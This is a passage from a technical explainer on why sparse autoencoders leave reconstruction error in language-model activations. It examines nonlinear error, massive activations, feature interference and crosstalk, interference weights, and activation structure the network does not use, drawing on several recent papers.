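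Such an observer can predict the remainder perfectly in the small example with the activations (3, 1) and (−3, −1). The SAE with one latent leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which the observer can compute from each activation by setting the first number to zero and keeping the second.

For the activations (3, 0) and (3, 1), the SAE uses the direction (1, 0) and leaves remainders of (0, 0) and (0, 1). For (3, 4), it switches to the direction (0.6, 0.8) and leaves no remainder, since 5 · (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). As the second number of the activation goes from 0 to 1 to 4, the second number of the remainder goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0. This relationship is nonlinear because the SAE switches latents, and the best straight line accounts for only 1/13 of the variance.

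The same is true in general. Let $r$ be the part of the remainder that the linear map misses, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error. Then $e = Bx + b + r$, and the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = x - e = (I - B)x - b - r$$

where $I$ is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged. So $r$, with its sign reversed, is the part of the SAE's own output that no linear map of the activation can match. The split between linear and nonlinear error depends on how the SAE behaves as well as on what the activations contain.

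### Three sources of error

To interpret the split, Engels and colleagues proposed a model of the activations, in which a sparse sum of features comes with a dense component:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i w_i + \text{Dense}(x)$$

"Dense" covers whatever does not fit into a few directions. It might be Gaussian noise, as Gao and colleagues had suggested, or features that are not linear. They then assumed that an SAE with $m$ latents learns the $m$ most common features, but with slightly wrong strengths $\hat{a}_i$ and directions $\hat{w}_i$. Subtracting its reconstruction from the activation leaves

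$$e = \text{Dense}(x) + \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left(a_i w_i - \hat{a}_i \hat{w}_i\right)}_{\text{introduced error}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} a_i w_i}_{\text{features not yet learned}}$$

A larger dictionary should shrink only the last sum. Engels and colleagues also assumed that no linear map can predict the introduced error, because the SAE is a nonlinear function. If a linear map can recover everything else, the linear part of the remainder is the dense component plus the missing features, and the nonlinear part is the introduced error.

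Engels and colleagues applied this reading to layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs with an L0 of about 60 and between 16,000 and 1 million latents. They fitted the FVU of the reconstructions as $0.186 + 2.708\,N^{-0.317}$, where $N$ is the number of latents. After they added the linear prediction to the reconstruction, the FVU was about 0.122 at every SAE size. The values below are calculated from these two fits.

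| Latents | FVU | Part that shrinks with size | Linear part that stays | Nonlinear part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 131,072 | 0.251 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.219 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| No limit | 0.186 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.122 |

If the model and its assumptions are right, the SAE's own mistakes make up about two thirds of the floor and the dense component makes up the other third. Only that third, 0.064, could then be the kind of noise that Gao and colleagues had in mind.

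The last row is an extrapolation from the fitted formula. An SAE would need about 47 million latents to come within 0.01 of the floor, 45 times as many as the largest SAE in the data. Shi and colleagues point out that a constant in such a fit does not prove that some error is irreducible for every method. At four other layers of the two Gemma models, the nonlinear part also shrank somewhat as the dictionaries grew.

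### Do the two parts differ?

Engels and colleagues ran several experiments to check whether the linear and nonlinear parts really are different things. One of them reused the prediction of squared length. Suppose a vector is a sum of features along perpendicular directions of length 1, and each feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength. With two features of strengths 2 and 3, the squared length is 4, 9 or 13, depending on which are present. The weighted sum that uses $2w_1 + 3w_2$ as its weights gives 4, 9 and 13 as well, so it predicts the squared length perfectly. The prediction gets worse if the strengths vary. For strengths that follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, the best weighted sum accounts for 9/11, or 82%, of the variance. (Engels and colleagues print a correlation of 0.73 for this case, but the moments of the distribution give 0.90.)

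A sparse sum of features should therefore score high. Whole activations scored almost 100%. The nonlinear part of the remainder scored clearly lower than the linear part, which suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that a larger SAE could still learn. But variable strengths or overlapping directions also lower the score, so the test does not show that such features are absent.

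Engels and colleagues then trained a new SAE on each part. They used the remainders of an SAE with 16,000 latents, because the linear and nonlinear parts of those remainders were about equal in size. After about 100 million tokens, the new SAEs had an FVU of 0.59 on the nonlinear part and 0.54 on the linear part. They also had a language model describe 1,000 latents from each SAE and then predict, from each description alone, where the latent would be active. The predictions were about 5 percentage points more accurate for the linear part.

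These differences are in the expected direction but small. Both SAEs left more than half of the variance unexplained, and even the SAE for the nonlinear part explained 41%. That SAE should explain some variance, because the nonlinear part is a piece of the original SAE's output, which is a sum of a few latents.

The researchers also measured how much each part matters to the network's predictions. They replaced the activation at layer 20 with the reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear part, and compared the downstream loss with the loss from the reconstruction alone. Each part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps a slightly larger effect for the linear part, so the later layers respond to both. The nonlinear part should reduce the loss whether it is structure that the SAE missed or a mistake that the SAE made, because adding it back brings the vector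 closer to the original activation in either case.

If the nonlinear part came from an encoder that picks the wrong latents, a better way of picking them should reduce it. Engels and colleagues tried gradient pursuit, which builds a reconstruction from the SAE's existing directions, adding at each step the one that best fits what is still missing. They allowed it as many latents per activation as the SAE had used. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. So if the nonlinear part is introduced error, most of it must come from the dictionary's directions or from the limit on the number of latents.

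Information from earlier in the network helped more. A layer's activation is the sum of the previous layer's activation and the outputs of two components. Reconstructions from SAEs trained on these three parts predicted between 4% and 14% of the variance of the nonlinear part and between 6% and 10% of the variance of the whole remainder. The reconstruction at layer 20 predicted 50% of the variance of the nonlinear part, but Engels and colleagues warn that this may be misleading, because the nonlinear part is partly a function of that reconstruction.

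### Planted noise

All of this depends on whether the linear map separates the dense component from the introduced error. Nobody knows the true amounts of each in a real activation, so Engels and colleagues made artificial activations. They started with the output of an SAE with 16,000 latents, which is a sparse sum of known directions, and ran it through the same SAE again. They removed some of the latents to imitate features not yet learned, added Gaussian noise to the input to imitate the dense component, and added Gaussian noise to the output to imitate the introduced error.

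The estimated dense component had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise in the input and 0.10 with the noise in the output. The estimated introduced error had correlations of 0.14 and 0.90. These correlations show that each estimate rises with the corresponding noise, but not that the amounts are right, so they are weak evidence for dividing the floor into 0.064 and 0.122.

The same method failed on different artificial data. Each activation was a sum of about 100 directions from a set of 100,000 random directions in a 4,000-dimensional space, and the simulated SAE's only error was to leave out some of the directions. There was no noise, so the linear map should have recovered whatever was missing. Instead, the unexplained variance rose and then fell in a parabola as Engels and colleagues left out more directions.

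A short calculation explains the shape. Let $s$ be the part that the SAE rebuilds and $u$ the part it leaves out, let $p$ be the share of $u$ in the total variance, and suppose that $s$ and $u$ are uncorrelated and that $u$ has this same share in every direction. The best linear guess at $u$ is then $px$, and it misses by

$$u - p(s + u) = (1 - p)u - ps$$

The variance of this vector, as a share of the total, is

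$$(1-p)^2 p + p^2 (1-p) = p(1-p)$$

This is a parabola that peaks at 0.25 when $p = 1/2$. At that point, the method would classify a quarter of the variance as introduced error even though the SAE had introduced none.

Engels and colleagues suspect that random directions are a poor imitation of a language model's activations, and they cite other work that reached the same conclusion. On real activations, the remainder for the SAE with 16,384 latents is 0.311 of the variance. The formula then gives a nonlinear part of 0.214, but the measured value is 0.122. This suggests that the real remainder is concentrated in certain directions, where a linear map can pick it out. But overlap between missing and learned directions could account for an unknown part of the 0.122. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that if there is overlap, the nonlinear part is only an upper limit on the introduced error.

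### What the split can show about noise

The split between the linear and nonlinear parts measures whether the missing material has directions of its own. Both noise and unlearned features can have them, so the split does not separate noise from structure, as the calculation above shows. If an activation contained Gaussian noise and the SAE rebuilt everything else perfectly, the remainder would be pure noise. A linear map could copy that noise from the activation with an $R^2$ of 100% if the noise had a set of directions to itself. If the noise instead made up 10% of the variance in every direction, the $R^2$ would be only 10%, and most of the noise would end up in the nonlinear part. Unlearned features would behave in the same way.

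A score of 95% for predicting the squared length of the remainder is also compatible with a large Gaussian component. A Gemma 2 9B activation has 3,584 entries, and the squared length of a Gaussian vector with that many independent entries of equal variance varies by only about 2.4% from one draw to the next. Noise like this would add almost the same amount to the squared length of every remainder, and the constant term in the prediction would account for that amount.

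The linear map predicted up to 72% of the remainder, so the remainder can't consist only of SAE mistakes that have no linear relationship with the activation. Engels and colleagues conclude that the activations contain large subspaces that SAEs mostly fail to learn. This doesn't establish whether those subspaces contain anything meaningful.

### The size depends on the yardstick

FVU can greatly understate the remainder for most of the activation. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, traced this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries at a few token positions. Early layers write these values, which draw the attention of later layers to those positions. Massive activations can make a single direction account for nearly all of the variance. This direction is the first principal component, along which the activations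 vary most.

If it holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the FVU is a weighted average:

$$\text{FVU} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{first}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs rebuild the first component almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes and the FVU understates the error in the other directions by a factor of about $1/(1 - w_1)$. For the open language model Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance. Outside the first principal component, they left 33.0% of the variance unexplained, about 890 times the reported FVU.

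The small example shows the same effect. The activations (3, 1) and (−3, −1) gave an FVU of 1/10. Suppose we add two massive activations, (300, 0) and (−300, 0), and the SAE rebuilds both exactly. The average squared remainder is now 0.5 and the average squared distance from the mean is 45,005, so the FVU drops to about 0.00001. The SAE still rebuilds the original two activations no better than before, because it misses their second number completely.

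In DINOv2-base, a vision model, Delisle and Tan found that 1.3% of the total variance was unexplained, compared with 34.3% of the variance outside the first component. In the language models they tested, 12% to 33% of the variance outside that component was unexplained with 64 latents per activation.

This does not undermine the floors Engels and colleagues found. Delisle and Tan also checked publicly released SAEs, and for the collections Engels and colleagues used, the error outside the first component was typically only 2 to 5% larger than the total FVU. Leaving out the first 200 tokens of each passage probably helped too, since massive activations often occur at the start of a text. In Llama 3.1 8B, excluding just the first position lowered the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%.

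For other SAEs the choice matters a great deal. In Gemma Scope 2, a newer collection for Google's Gemma models, the error outside the first component was about 2.1 times the total. In a collection for Qwen models it was about 99 times the total, but this fell to about 1.03 after Delisle and Tan removed the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths. Gao and colleagues rescaled every activation to the same length before training their SAEs. For one of these SAEs, trained on GPT-2, Delisle and Tan measured a ratio of 1.03 on the rescaled activations and 10.9 on the original ones.

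The choice of error measure can change which of two SAEs scores better. Whitening rescales the activations so that all directions have about the same variance. Delisle and Tan found that training on whitened activations from Qwen-2.5-7B reduced the error outside the first component by 39.4% but made the total error 2.4 times as large. They preferred to remove the first component before training and add it back to the output. This reduced the error outside that component by 0.8% to 33.9%, depending on the model, in part because a standard SAE can use about 63 of its 64 latents on the first component when the input has a massive activation. Part of such an SAE's error therefore arises because it has few latents left for the other components.

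Ignoring the first component would not give a neutral measure either, because the network uses it. At most layers of GPT-2 small, activations at the first position are more than ten times as long as those at other positions. Gao and colleagues found that SAEs reconstructed these activations with unusually low relative error, but replacing them with their reconstructions hurt the network's predictions more than doing the same at other positions.

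The remainder can also be measured by how much of the input's influence on the output passes through it, instead of by its variance. Shi and colleagues describe work by Ameisen and colleagues, who replaced parts of an 18-layer language model with sparse dictionaries and traced the paths from input to output. With separate dictionaries for each layer, 63% of the influence, weighted by path strength, passed through a remainder at some point. With dictionaries of the same total size that could write to several layers at once, the share was 39%. These shares depend on path length as well as dictionary quality, because longer paths have more chances to pass through a remainder, and no formula converts them into an FVU.

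## Is the remainder interference between features that share dimensions?

Interference is the error that overlapping features cause in each other's readings. It leaves no remainder on its own, because it changes the readings without adding anything to the activation. It can still cause a remainder indirectly, when an SAE reconstructs the activation from those readings without correcting the error.

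### Reading one feature among many

Suppose the activation is a sum of features, $x = \sum_j a_j w_j$, and every direction $w_j$ has length 1. The simplest way to read the strength of feature $i$ is to take the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction:

$$w_i \cdot x = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\,(w_j \cdot w_i)$$

The term $a_i$ is the correct value, and the sum is the interference, or crosstalk. Each other active feature contributes its strength times its overlap with feature $i$, so a feature whose direction is perpendicular to that of feature $i$ contributes nothing.

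The size of the crosstalk is easy to work out for random directions. In $m$ dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors has an average of 0 and a variance of $1/m$. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so a typical overlap is 1/48, or about 0.02. If 50 features are active at strength 1, the reading of any one of them includes 49 such overlaps. Their variances add, and the crosstalk has a standard deviation of

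$$\sqrt{49/2304} = 7/48 \approx 0.15$$

About two thirds of the time, then, an active feature reads between 0.85 and 1.15.

Whether that is a lot depends on how many features the observer has to check. If the observer counts a feature as active when its reading exceeds 0.5, crosstalk produces a false reading for about one inactive feature in 2,900. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, this adds five or six false readings to the 50 real ones. In a dictionary of a million, it adds roughly 350, so most of the features the observer counts as active are inactive. Raising the threshold to 0.7 cuts the false readings in the larger dictionary to about one, but the observer then misses about one of the 50 real features.

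Real feature directions are not random, but no other arrangement has much less average squared overlap than random directions do. For $d$ unit directions in $m$ dimensions, Shi and colleagues give a lower limit of $d(d-m)/m$ on the sum of the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs. With a million features in 2,304 dimensions, the average squared overlap is at least 99.8% of its value for random directions. With 16,384 features, it is at least 86%.

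A network can do better by choosing which features overlap. Two features disturb each other's strengths only when both are active, as Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, point out. They define the effective interference between two latents of an SAE as

$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the overlap of the directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of inputs on which both latents are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. Take an overlap of 0.6 between latents that are active together on 1% of inputs, with an average product of 2. The effective interference is 0.012. An overlap of only 0.02 gives the same figure if the latents are active together on 30% of inputs. If they are never active together, it is zero whatever the overlap. The sign matters as well. When $I_{ij}$ is positive,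 the two contributions reinforce each other and make the reconstruction longer, and when it is negative they partly cancel.

### When features cancel

The extreme case is two features on a single axis, one in the direction +1 and the other in the direction −1. The activation is one number, $x = a_1 - a_2$. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can still read both features, as $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$. If only the first is active, at strength 1, then $x = 1$ and the readings are 1 and 0. If only the second is active, at strength 1, then $x = -1$ and the readings are 0 and 1. If both are active at strength 1, then $x = 0$, the same as when neither is active. Elhage and colleagues found that small networks trained to store sparse features often arrange them in opposite pairs like this.

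How much of each feature's variance is noise depends on how rare the features are and how the observer reads them. Shi and colleagues work out the case in which each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the other. The ReLU reading accounts for a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, which is 99% when $p$ is 1%. The best linear reading accounts for 50%, however rare the features are, so the other half is noise to an observer who can only scale and add.

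When both features are active, no one can recover them from this activation. The same can happen with three features in a plane at 120° to each other. If only one is active, a ReLU recovers it exactly, because its overlaps with the other two are negative. If all three are active at equal strength, they sum to zero. Both collisions destroy information without any randomness.

### A correct decomposition leaves nothing over

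In the notation of Shi and colleagues, an activation may also contain a leftover term $\xi$ that belongs to no feature. Reading it along a direction $v_i$ then gives three parts:

$$v_i \cdot x = \underbrace{(v_i \cdot w_i)\,a_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} (v_i \cdot w_j)\,a_j}_{\text{crosstalk}} + \underbrace{v_i \cdot \xi}_{\text{leftover}}$$

Interference between features is separate from the remainder. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, the remainder is exactly zero because the activations consist entirely of features. Anyone who knew every feature's direction and strength could reconstruct each activation perfectly, however badly the features interfere.

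The earlier activation (3, 1) is exactly 2.25 times (1, 0) plus 1.25 times (0.6, 0.8), so there is no remainder, even though reading the first feature gives 3 rather than 2.25.

Features can cancel each other completely without producing a remainder. When two features with opposite directions are both active at strength 1, the activation is 0. An SAE that outputs 0 then has a remainder of 0 but misses both features. An SAE can therefore have a small remainder and still identify the wrong features.

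In the equation that writes an activation as a sum of features plus noise, the noise term can't be interference if the sum includes every feature. Elhage and colleagues use the word differently when they suggest that real networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks", in which the same features would not interfere. Their noise is the difference between the real network's computation and the imagined network's, whereas the remainder is the difference between an activation and its reconstruction.

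### How interference gets into the remainder

An SAE has to estimate the features' strengths from the activation. If it uses the raw readings, the crosstalk goes into the reconstruction. Suppose an SAE has the right two directions for (3, 1), may use both, and reads each feature along its own direction. The readings are 3 and 2.6, which give a reconstruction of (4.56, 2.08) and a remainder of (−1.56, −1.08), with a squared length of 3.6. Using both of the right latents at these wrong strengths is worse than using only the first, which left a remainder of (0, 1), with a squared length of 1.

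Costa and Tolooshams derive a general identity for this. For an SAE that encodes and decodes with the same unit directions and has no offsets, every active latent satisfies

$$\sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\,z_j + w_i \cdot e = 0$$

where $z_j$ is the strength that the SAE assigns to latent $j$, $e$ is the remainder, and the sum runs over the other active latents. In the example, the crosstalk on the first latent is 0.6 × 2.6 = 1.56, and the remainder measured along its direction is −1.56. All of the crosstalk between active latents turns up in the remainder, with its sign reversed.

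Most SAEs have separate encoder and decoder matrices, so the encoder can correct for this interference. An encoder that reads the first feature along (1, −0.75) and the second along (0, 1.25) gets 2.25 and 1.25 exactly. But this correction is right only for this pair of features, and the same encoder has to handle every other combination too. Shi and colleagues show that a single linear map that reads every combination of $k$ active features accurately needs a number of dimensions that grows almost as fast as $k^2$, while a procedure that searches for the sparsest explanation of each activation needs a number that grows like $k \log(d/k)$. For $k = 50$ active features out of $d = 1{,}000{,}000$, these expressions come to 2,500 and about 500. Both leave out constant factors, so they aren't estimates for a real model, but they show how an activation could contain every feature intact while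 a one-step encoder misreads some of them.

Features are especially hard to read when their directions are far from perpendicular. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6) and both are active at strength 1. The activation is (0.2, 0.6), and its dot product with each direction gives a reading of 0.2 instead of 1. Multiplying each direction by its reading and adding the results gives a reconstruction of (0.04, 0.12). The remainder has 64% of the activation's squared length.

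Interference can also make the remainder smaller. The SAE that used one latent for (3, 1) gave the first feature a strength of 3, although its true strength was 2.25. The extra 0.75 was crosstalk, which absorbed part of the second feature. With the true strength, the remainder would have been the whole missing feature, (0.75, 1), with a squared length of about 1.56 instead of 1. Training an SAE to minimise its reconstruction error favours incorrect strengths like this one.

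The gradient pursuit experiment by Engels and colleagues is the best available evidence on how much encoding mistakes matter in practice. They chose the latents by a stepwise search, which should repair many of the misreadings described above, but this lowered the FVU by only 3 to 5%. Crosstalk in the encoder therefore seems to explain a small part of the remainder for those SAEs.

The true share could be larger, because a stepwise search does not always find the best combination and because the directions were learned together with the flawed encoder and may be wrong too. Costa and Tolooshams show that an SAE with shared unit directions and no offsets can assign the best strengths to all combinations of a given set of latents only if those latents are perpendicular. Training therefore pushes apart latents that are active together, even if the network's own features overlap. In their experiments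 with SAEs for Pythia-160M, a small open language model, latents that were active together overlapped less in the more constrained designs than in designs with offsets or separate encoders.

### Interference in the weights

Overlap also affects the connections between features in different layers. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note by researchers at Anthropic, studied this in a network so small that the right answer is known. The network takes 100 feature values $f$, each nonzero 2% of the time, compresses them to 20 numbers, and tries to recover them:

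$$f' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top} W f + b)$$

The entries of the 100 × 100 matrix $U = W^{\top}W$ are called virtual weights, and $U_{ij}$ is the strength with which feature $j$ drives output $i$. The task is to return every feature unchanged, so the ideal matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The network cannot build this matrix with 20 dimensions. If all 100 directions had length 1, the off-diagonal entries would have a root mean square of at least 0.2.

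Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of an interference weight. The first is the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value. Under the second, a virtual weight is interference if setting it to zero leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it. The definitions give different results when, for example, a weight should be 1 and training produced 0.9. The difference of −0.1 is interference under the first definition, but under the second the entire weight is real, because setting it to zero would raise the loss.

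They then trained the same network again with a different seed and plotted the weights of the two networks against each other. The real weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights were independent between the two. They had stopped training both networks early because this better matched patterns seen in a real language model. After full training, the real weights agreed perfectly, and the interference weights became more structured but still did not agree.

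On this basis, the note describes interference weights as "essentially noise" and remarks that the model doesn't "want to have them". In plainer terms, the weights raise the loss or at least do not lower it. If every feature could have a dimension of its own and training continued, they would disappear. A footnote weakens this considerably:

- Features are rarely perfectly clean, so the loss can slightly favour some interference weights.
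- A network with more dimensions might use the extra room to create new overlaps.
- It might also learn connections that the compressed network never had, or restore weights that compression had shrunk.

The note therefore proposes a more practical test, learning which virtual weights can be switched off, with a small penalty on those that stay on. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which presents a method for ranking the parts of a network by importance, tried something similar on a version of the toy model with 128 features. Keeping only the highest-ranked virtual weights gave a lower test loss than keeping all of them, as one would expect if some were harmful.

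In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), from the same group, looked for such weights in a real language model. They trained a transformer with one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 numbers. In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the token "E" should follow "IN", but the largest direct connection from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight usually has little effect because the other paths through the network outweigh it. Whenever it does affect a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

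This example has interference but no remainder, because it doesn't involve an SAE. The connection runs from a known input token through the residual stream to a known output token, so nothing has to be reconstructed from a learned dictionary. A remainder appears only in another part of the analysis, where Turner and colleagues replace the network's middle component with a transcoder, an SAE-like network that predicts a component's output from its input. They treat the transcoder's error as a separate term.

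Their measurements also count against a clean split of the weights into signal and noise. The network has about 331 million virtual weights, and a large majority of them hardly matter. Removing the 70% with the least effect on its output probabilities raised the loss by about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But in a random sample, 48% of the weights lowered the loss on average, if only slightly. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, and there was no gap between effective and ineffective ones.

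### Does interference repeat across networks?

In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that different networks share interference patterns to some extent. Using SAEs trained on two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small, they identified pairs of features that are unrelated in meaning but interfere with each other. Patterns common to both models also predicted how the outputs of much larger models would shift, including Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. They conclude that the interference is not purely random and reflects some organisation common to different models.

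This finding and the toy result can both be right. Gong and colleagues looked at patterns that two models already shared, so their finding doesn't show what proportion of all interference is shared. The features in the main toy model were also statistically independent, so nothing in the data favoured one overlap over another, and the arrangement depended on the seed. In text, some properties often occur together and others almost never do, so the data can favour some overlaps over others. Even with a toy model, two training runs can end in the same arrangement. When Olah and colleagues built a more realistic version, they had to search for settings that avoided this.

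Correlations in the data can almost completely determine how features are arranged. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Stevinson and colleagues on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. In small networks trained independently, the share of these inputs that also made another network fail rose from 5% to 98% as correlations between the inputs constrained the geometry of the features. Some pairs of features that look unrelated to a person may therefore overlap because of regularities in the training text.

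Three magnets at the corners of a triangle, each able to point up or down, form what physicists call a frustrated system if forces push neighbours to point in opposite directions. At least two magnets must point the same way, and the system has six equally good arrangements, whereas two magnets have two. Similarly, more than $m$ feature directions in $m$ dimensions cannot all be perpendicular, and many arrangements come close to the least possible overlap. Training ends in one of these arrangements, which then stays the same on every forward pass. Physicists would call this quenched disorder, meaning disorder that is set when the system forms and does not change afterwards.

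On this view, interference can be noise across networks even though it is fixed within each one. Retraining with a different seed would change an overlap that came from the original seed. It would reproduce an overlap that came from the data, so calling that overlap "noise" would be misleading even when comparing networks.

### How much interference a computation can tolerate

When a layer computes with features, interference between them can become part of a later activation. Suppose a layer reads 16,384 features from an activation in which 50 are active at strength 1, applies a ReLU to each reading, and writes each result to the residual stream along its own direction. About half of the inactive features have a positive reading because of interference. The squared strengths of these false readings add up to about 177, compared with about 51 for the real ones. Most of what the layer writes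 would then be thousands of small, unintended contributions. No short list of latents could rebuild this dense component, so an SAE would leave much of it in the remainder.

A negative offset prevents most of this. If the layer subtracts 0.5 before applying the ReLU, only five or six inactive features still produce an output, averaging about 0.04 each. The offset also reduces the active features to about 0.5, but the network can compensate with larger weights. In their trained toy models, Elhage and colleagues found both a slightly negative offset and longer feature directions that compensate for it.

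The same arithmetic gives a rough limit on how many features can be active at once. Among $d$ random readings, the largest crosstalk is usually about $\sqrt{2 \ln d}$ standard deviations. For this to stay below 0.5 with $k$ active features, $k$ can be at most

$$k \approx \frac{m}{8 \ln d}$$

With 2,304 dimensions, that allows about 30 features out of 16,384 to be active at once, or about 21 out of a million. The limit falls slowly as the dictionary grows, so a network can add many more features far more easily than it can have more of them active at once.

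This limit applies to typical inputs, where the overlaps have random signs and largely cancel. If 49 overlaps of 1/48 all had the same sign, they would add up to 49/48, more than the feature's own strength. Elhage and colleagues constructed small disturbances that exploit this in their toy model. As superposition formed, the model became more than three times as vulnerable to disturbances limited to a tenth of the average size of the inputs.

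A layer can also compute with features despite interference between them. Shi and colleagues review a construction by Hänni and colleagues that detects, for every pair of features, whether both are active. Each neuron is connected to a random selection of features and has an offset of −1, so it responds only when at least two of its features are active. Averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both A and B shows whether those two features are active together. Other active pairs set off some of these neurons too, but averaging over many neurons keeps the error small. The number of neurons needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error, so halving the error takes about four times as many neurons.

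Even small errors can add up over many layers. Hänni and colleagues insert a correction layer after each computing layer to round every feature back to 0 or 1, which doubles the depth of the network. Their argument for deep networks is a proof sketch. Some researchers have taken activation plateaus, regions where a small shift in an activation barely changes the output, as a sign that trained networks correct errors too.

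Whether training finds such constructions is less clear. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over a small network with 50 neurons that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. Braun and colleagues found that it did better than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, and took this as evidence that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the network had gained this advantage by reproducing crosstalk that was part of the required output. The features reached the network through random overlapping directions, and those overlaps mixed a little of each feature into that output. When Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

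Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim studied the task without the mixing. When they trained the network on the usual squared error, it handled only half of the features. When they raised the errors to the fourth power instead, which penalizes a few large errors more heavily than many small ones, it learned to share neurons among features. Each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, each neuron handled 10 to 12 features, and the outputs had about 81% of their correct strength.

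## Is the remainder structure that the network never uses?

A network that tolerates interference gives almost the same output with or without a small disturbance in its activations. The remainder might consist mostly of such disturbances, or of other things that later layers do not respond to. If so, it could have plenty of structure and the network would still make the same predictions without it.

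### Decodable and used

Researchers often test what information an activation contains by training a probe, a small and usually linear model that predicts some property from the activation. If the probe succeeds, the activation contains information about that property, but later layers may not use it.

In the earlier example, the next layer reads only the first number of an activation $x = (a, b)$ and doubles it. A probe that reads the second number recovers $b$ perfectly, although $b$ has no effect on the output.

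FVU cannot show whether the network uses the remainder. If $a$ has variance 1 and $b$ has variance 9, an SAE that reconstructs only $b$ has an FVU of 0.1 but loses everything the next layer uses, while an SAE that reconstructs only $a$ has an FVU of 0.9 and leaves the output unchanged.

Real transformers complicate the picture because they normalise an activation before a layer reads it. In the simplest version, the network divides the vector by its own length. A layer that reads only the first number then receives

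$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}}$$

For $a = 3$, this is 1 when $b = 0$ and 0.6 when $b = 4$, so $b$ changes the layer's input even though the layer gives $b$ no weight. The result is also 0.6 when $b = -4$, so the network responds to the size of $b$ but not its sign, while a probe recovers both. Small values of $b$ have little effect, and for $b = 0.3$ the result is 0.995.

The remainder can have the same indirect effect. Suppose it is perpendicular to the reconstruction and accounts for 20% of the activation's squared length. Deleting it shortens the vector, and normalisation then multiplies every reading of the reconstruction by $1/\sqrt{0.8}$, an increase of about 12%. An experimenter who deletes the remainder therefore changes both the content of the activation and its length.

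Directions with exactly no effect are probably rare in the residual stream, so "unused" there most likely means "used very little". In Gemma 2 2B, the matrix that turns the final activation into logits has over a hundred times as many outputs as inputs. A change along any direction alters some of the logits unless the matrix happens to send that direction to zero.

### How unused structure could arise

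*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, by researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gives reasons to expect a lot of unused structure. It distinguishes features of the activations, which help describe how the activations are distributed, from features of the model, which the model's computations rely on. An SAE is trained only on the activations, so it may find features of the activations that are not features of the model.

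Such structure can come from the data. Suppose every input to a small network is a pair $(u, v)$ with $v = u^2$, and the network returns $u + v$. The activations trace a parabola. An SAE with enough latents can learn one for each short stretch of the curve, and a researcher might conclude that the network represents the parabola. But the network would compute $u + v$ the same way if the inputs filled the whole plane. Text contains far more regularities than a network of limited size can exploit, and many of the unused ones carry over into its activations.

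Computation itself is another source. The Apollo researchers describe a layer of ten neurons that approximates the function $t^2$. Three neurons are enough to show the effect. They compute $\text{ReLU}(t)$, $\text{ReLU}(t-1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(t-2)$, and the next matrix adds the results with weights 1, 2 and 2. For $t = 3$ the activation is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9.

The output depends only on the component of the activation along (1, 2, 2). At $t = 3$ this component accounts for 9 of the 14 units of squared length. At $t = 1$, where the activation is (1, 0, 0), it accounts for a ninth of the squared length. The rest of the activation is a by-product of building a curve out of straight pieces, and the next matrix maps it to zero.

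With a single circuit like this, a researcher could find the important direction by looking at the next matrix. The Apollo researchers then imagine a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions, using ten neurons for each, and writes the results to a residual stream with 10,000 dimensions. The circuits have to share neurons, so their subspaces overlap. The matrix that reduces 40,000 numbers to 10,000 ignores at least 30,000 dimensions, but a researcher can't tell which ones from the neurons' activations.

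The argument shows what can happen, but not how often it does. In the comments on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a defender of the argument agreed that it is "not a knockdown argument". It also doesn't imply that the unused structure is in the remainder. An SAE minimises squared error, so its latents will represent unused structure that has a lot of variance, and it may leave out something small that the network needs.

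### Interpretable latents in random networks

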